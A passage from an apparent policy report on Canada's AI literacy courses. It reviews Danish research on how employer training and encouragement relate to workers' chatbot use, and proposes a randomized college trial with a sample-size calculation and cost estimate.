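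A policy meant to improve judgment and increase adoption needs to measure the two separately. If use rises but people get no better at spotting errors, the course has promoted AI without improving judgment. If use falls, the course may have taught people about a product's real limits, or it may have scared them away from a tool that would have helped.

### Telling workers what AI can do

Denmark has some of the best evidence on whether telling workers about AI leads them to use it at work, because its researchers can link surveys to official records on jobs and pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, including teachers, accountants and software developers. They told some workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do for their jobs. This changed the workers' beliefs and intentions but had little effect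 on whether they used ChatGPT.

Among the workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, 50 to 60 percent still did not intend to use it for that task, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The published version of the study, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), lists employer restrictions and a perceived need for training as common obstacles.

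That second obstacle is a reason to offer courses, but the people who need them may not sign up. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, and were the ones who said they needed more training. Yet when the researchers offered information on how to use ChatGPT, men were more likely to sign up for it. A free course that people have to find for themselves could attract mostly people already comfortable with AI. Canada could reduce this problem by building the course into classes or paid working hours.

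### Employers' encouragement and training

Humlum and Vestergaard's later paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), examines what employers do, using answers from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The table shows the estimated chance that a typical worker in these occupations had ever used an AI chatbot at work.

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work |
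|---|---|
| None of the three measures below | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Offered training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Training is associated with a 28-percentage-point higher share of workers who have ever used a chatbot, and encouragement, which costs almost nothing, with a 35-point higher share. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation, and the results held after they allowed for the age, size and productivity of the firms. But employers chose what to offer, and some probably offered training because their staff were already using chatbots, so these differences are not reliable estimates of the effect of either one. "Ever used" also includes workers who tried a chatbot only once. Only 7 percent of workers used one daily when the employer did nothing, compared with 28 percent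 when it did all three.

Workers who received training alone also reported smaller benefits, such as time saved, than those who received encouragement. The researchers suggest that some employers offer training mainly to prevent misuse. Consistent with this, workers who had received training were especially likely to have new tasks involving AI ethics and compliance. A course designed to prevent misuse could succeed without increasing AI use.

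An employer that offers a course also tells its workers that they are allowed to use AI, which a public course can't do. An employee who finishes Essentials for Canadians at her library may still work for a company that blocks chatbots or has never mentioned them. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an experiment in which Dillon and colleagues offered Microsoft's AI assistant to randomly chosen workers, and whether those workers started using it depended strongly on which firm they worked for.

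The 41 percent in the first row matters for Canada's business target because it shows how widely workers can use AI at firms that have not adopted it. Those workers used chatbots without encouragement, a company tool or training. The owner of such a business in Canada could tell Statistics Canada in good faith that it had not used AI to produce anything. The federal courses could therefore increase the number of people who use AI at work but barely change the official adoption rate.

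Using chatbots more did not quickly lead to higher pay or shorter hours in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and recorded hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users up to December 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent, even for people who used chatbots every day. The effects may be larger today, because AI has become much more capable and agents can now do whole tasks that workers once did with a chatbot's help. But the result is a reason not to assume, as the British government does in its estimate, that each trained worker becomes 1 percent more productive.

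### How Canada could test its own course

Canada could answer several of these questions by having colleges and universities start the student course at different times, in random order. For example, among institutions that agree to make the course part of a first-year class, a random half could begin in September 2027 and the rest a year later. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be similar on average, so researchers could compare students who have taken the course with those still waiting for it.

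Researchers would test a sample of first-year students at every institution in early September, in October just after the first group finishes, and six months later in April. Every college could eventually offer the course, which should make the trial easier to accept.

The main test could have students judge 20 chatbot answers, ten of them false, and let them look things up. Including true answers is essential, given what happened in Estonia, because a student who rejected everything would then score 10 out of 20, the same as one who believed everything. The researchers could also have students set an AI agent's permissions for a made-up task, guess their own test scores and report what they use AI for. They should ask about essay writing and spreadsheet formatting separately, since a course could increase one use and reduce the other.

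The comparison should include every sampled student at an institution, whether or not they finished the course. Otherwise the researchers would be comparing the most diligent students in one group with everyone in the other. Amii offers the course online, so some students in the waiting group might take it anyway. The researchers would have to ask whether any did, because that would make the course look less effective than it is.

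The number of institutions needed depends on how large an effect the trial should be able to detect. A common formula for a trial like this is

k = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

where k is the number of institutions in each group, d is the effect in standard deviations, m is the number of students tested at each institution, and r measures how much more alike students at the same institution are than students in general. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of finding one that is.

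The French workshop raised final scores by about 0.3 standard deviations after two days. Some of that gain would probably fade, so 0.2 is a cautious assumption for six months. If scores on the 20-answer test have a standard deviation of 3, students would judge an average of 0.6 more answers correctly. With 50 students tested at each institution and r at 0.05, the formula gives 392 × 3.45 / 50, or just over 27, so the trial would need 28 institutions in each group, 56 in all.

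That is most of the consortium's 65 institutions, but the number changes a lot with the assumptions. The table gives the total number of institutions for both groups, with 50 students tested at each.

| Effect to detect (standard deviations) | r = 0.02 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 126 | 218 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 26 |

The study would need fewer institutions if the researchers used the September scores to adjust for how well each student did before the course. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the later ones, both among students and among institutions, the number needed falls from 56 to about 42. Some students will drop out. If 40 percent skip the April test, the researchers would have to recruit 84 students at each institution, or about 3,500 in total, to end up with 50 at each. Paying each student $20 per test would cost at most about $212,000, less than 2 percent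 of the initiative's budget, plus the cost of writing the tests and running the study.

The most important assumption is that the course is part of a class. If the course improved scores by 0.4 standard deviations among those who took it, and half the students did, the average effect across all students would be 0.2. If the course were optional and only 5 percent took it, the average effect would be 0.02, and the trial would need a hundred times as many institutions. Canada could not run a trial that large, and a course that so few students take would have little effect on the country's AI literacy.

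A trial in colleges would reveal little about business adoption. To study that, the innovation department could use the online assessment tool it has promised to business owners. It could give a random half of the firms that sign up access immediately and the rest access a year later. Before the second half got access, the department would ask all the firms Statistics Canada's question about using AI to produce goods or deliver services, and a separate question about what AI their employees use on their own.
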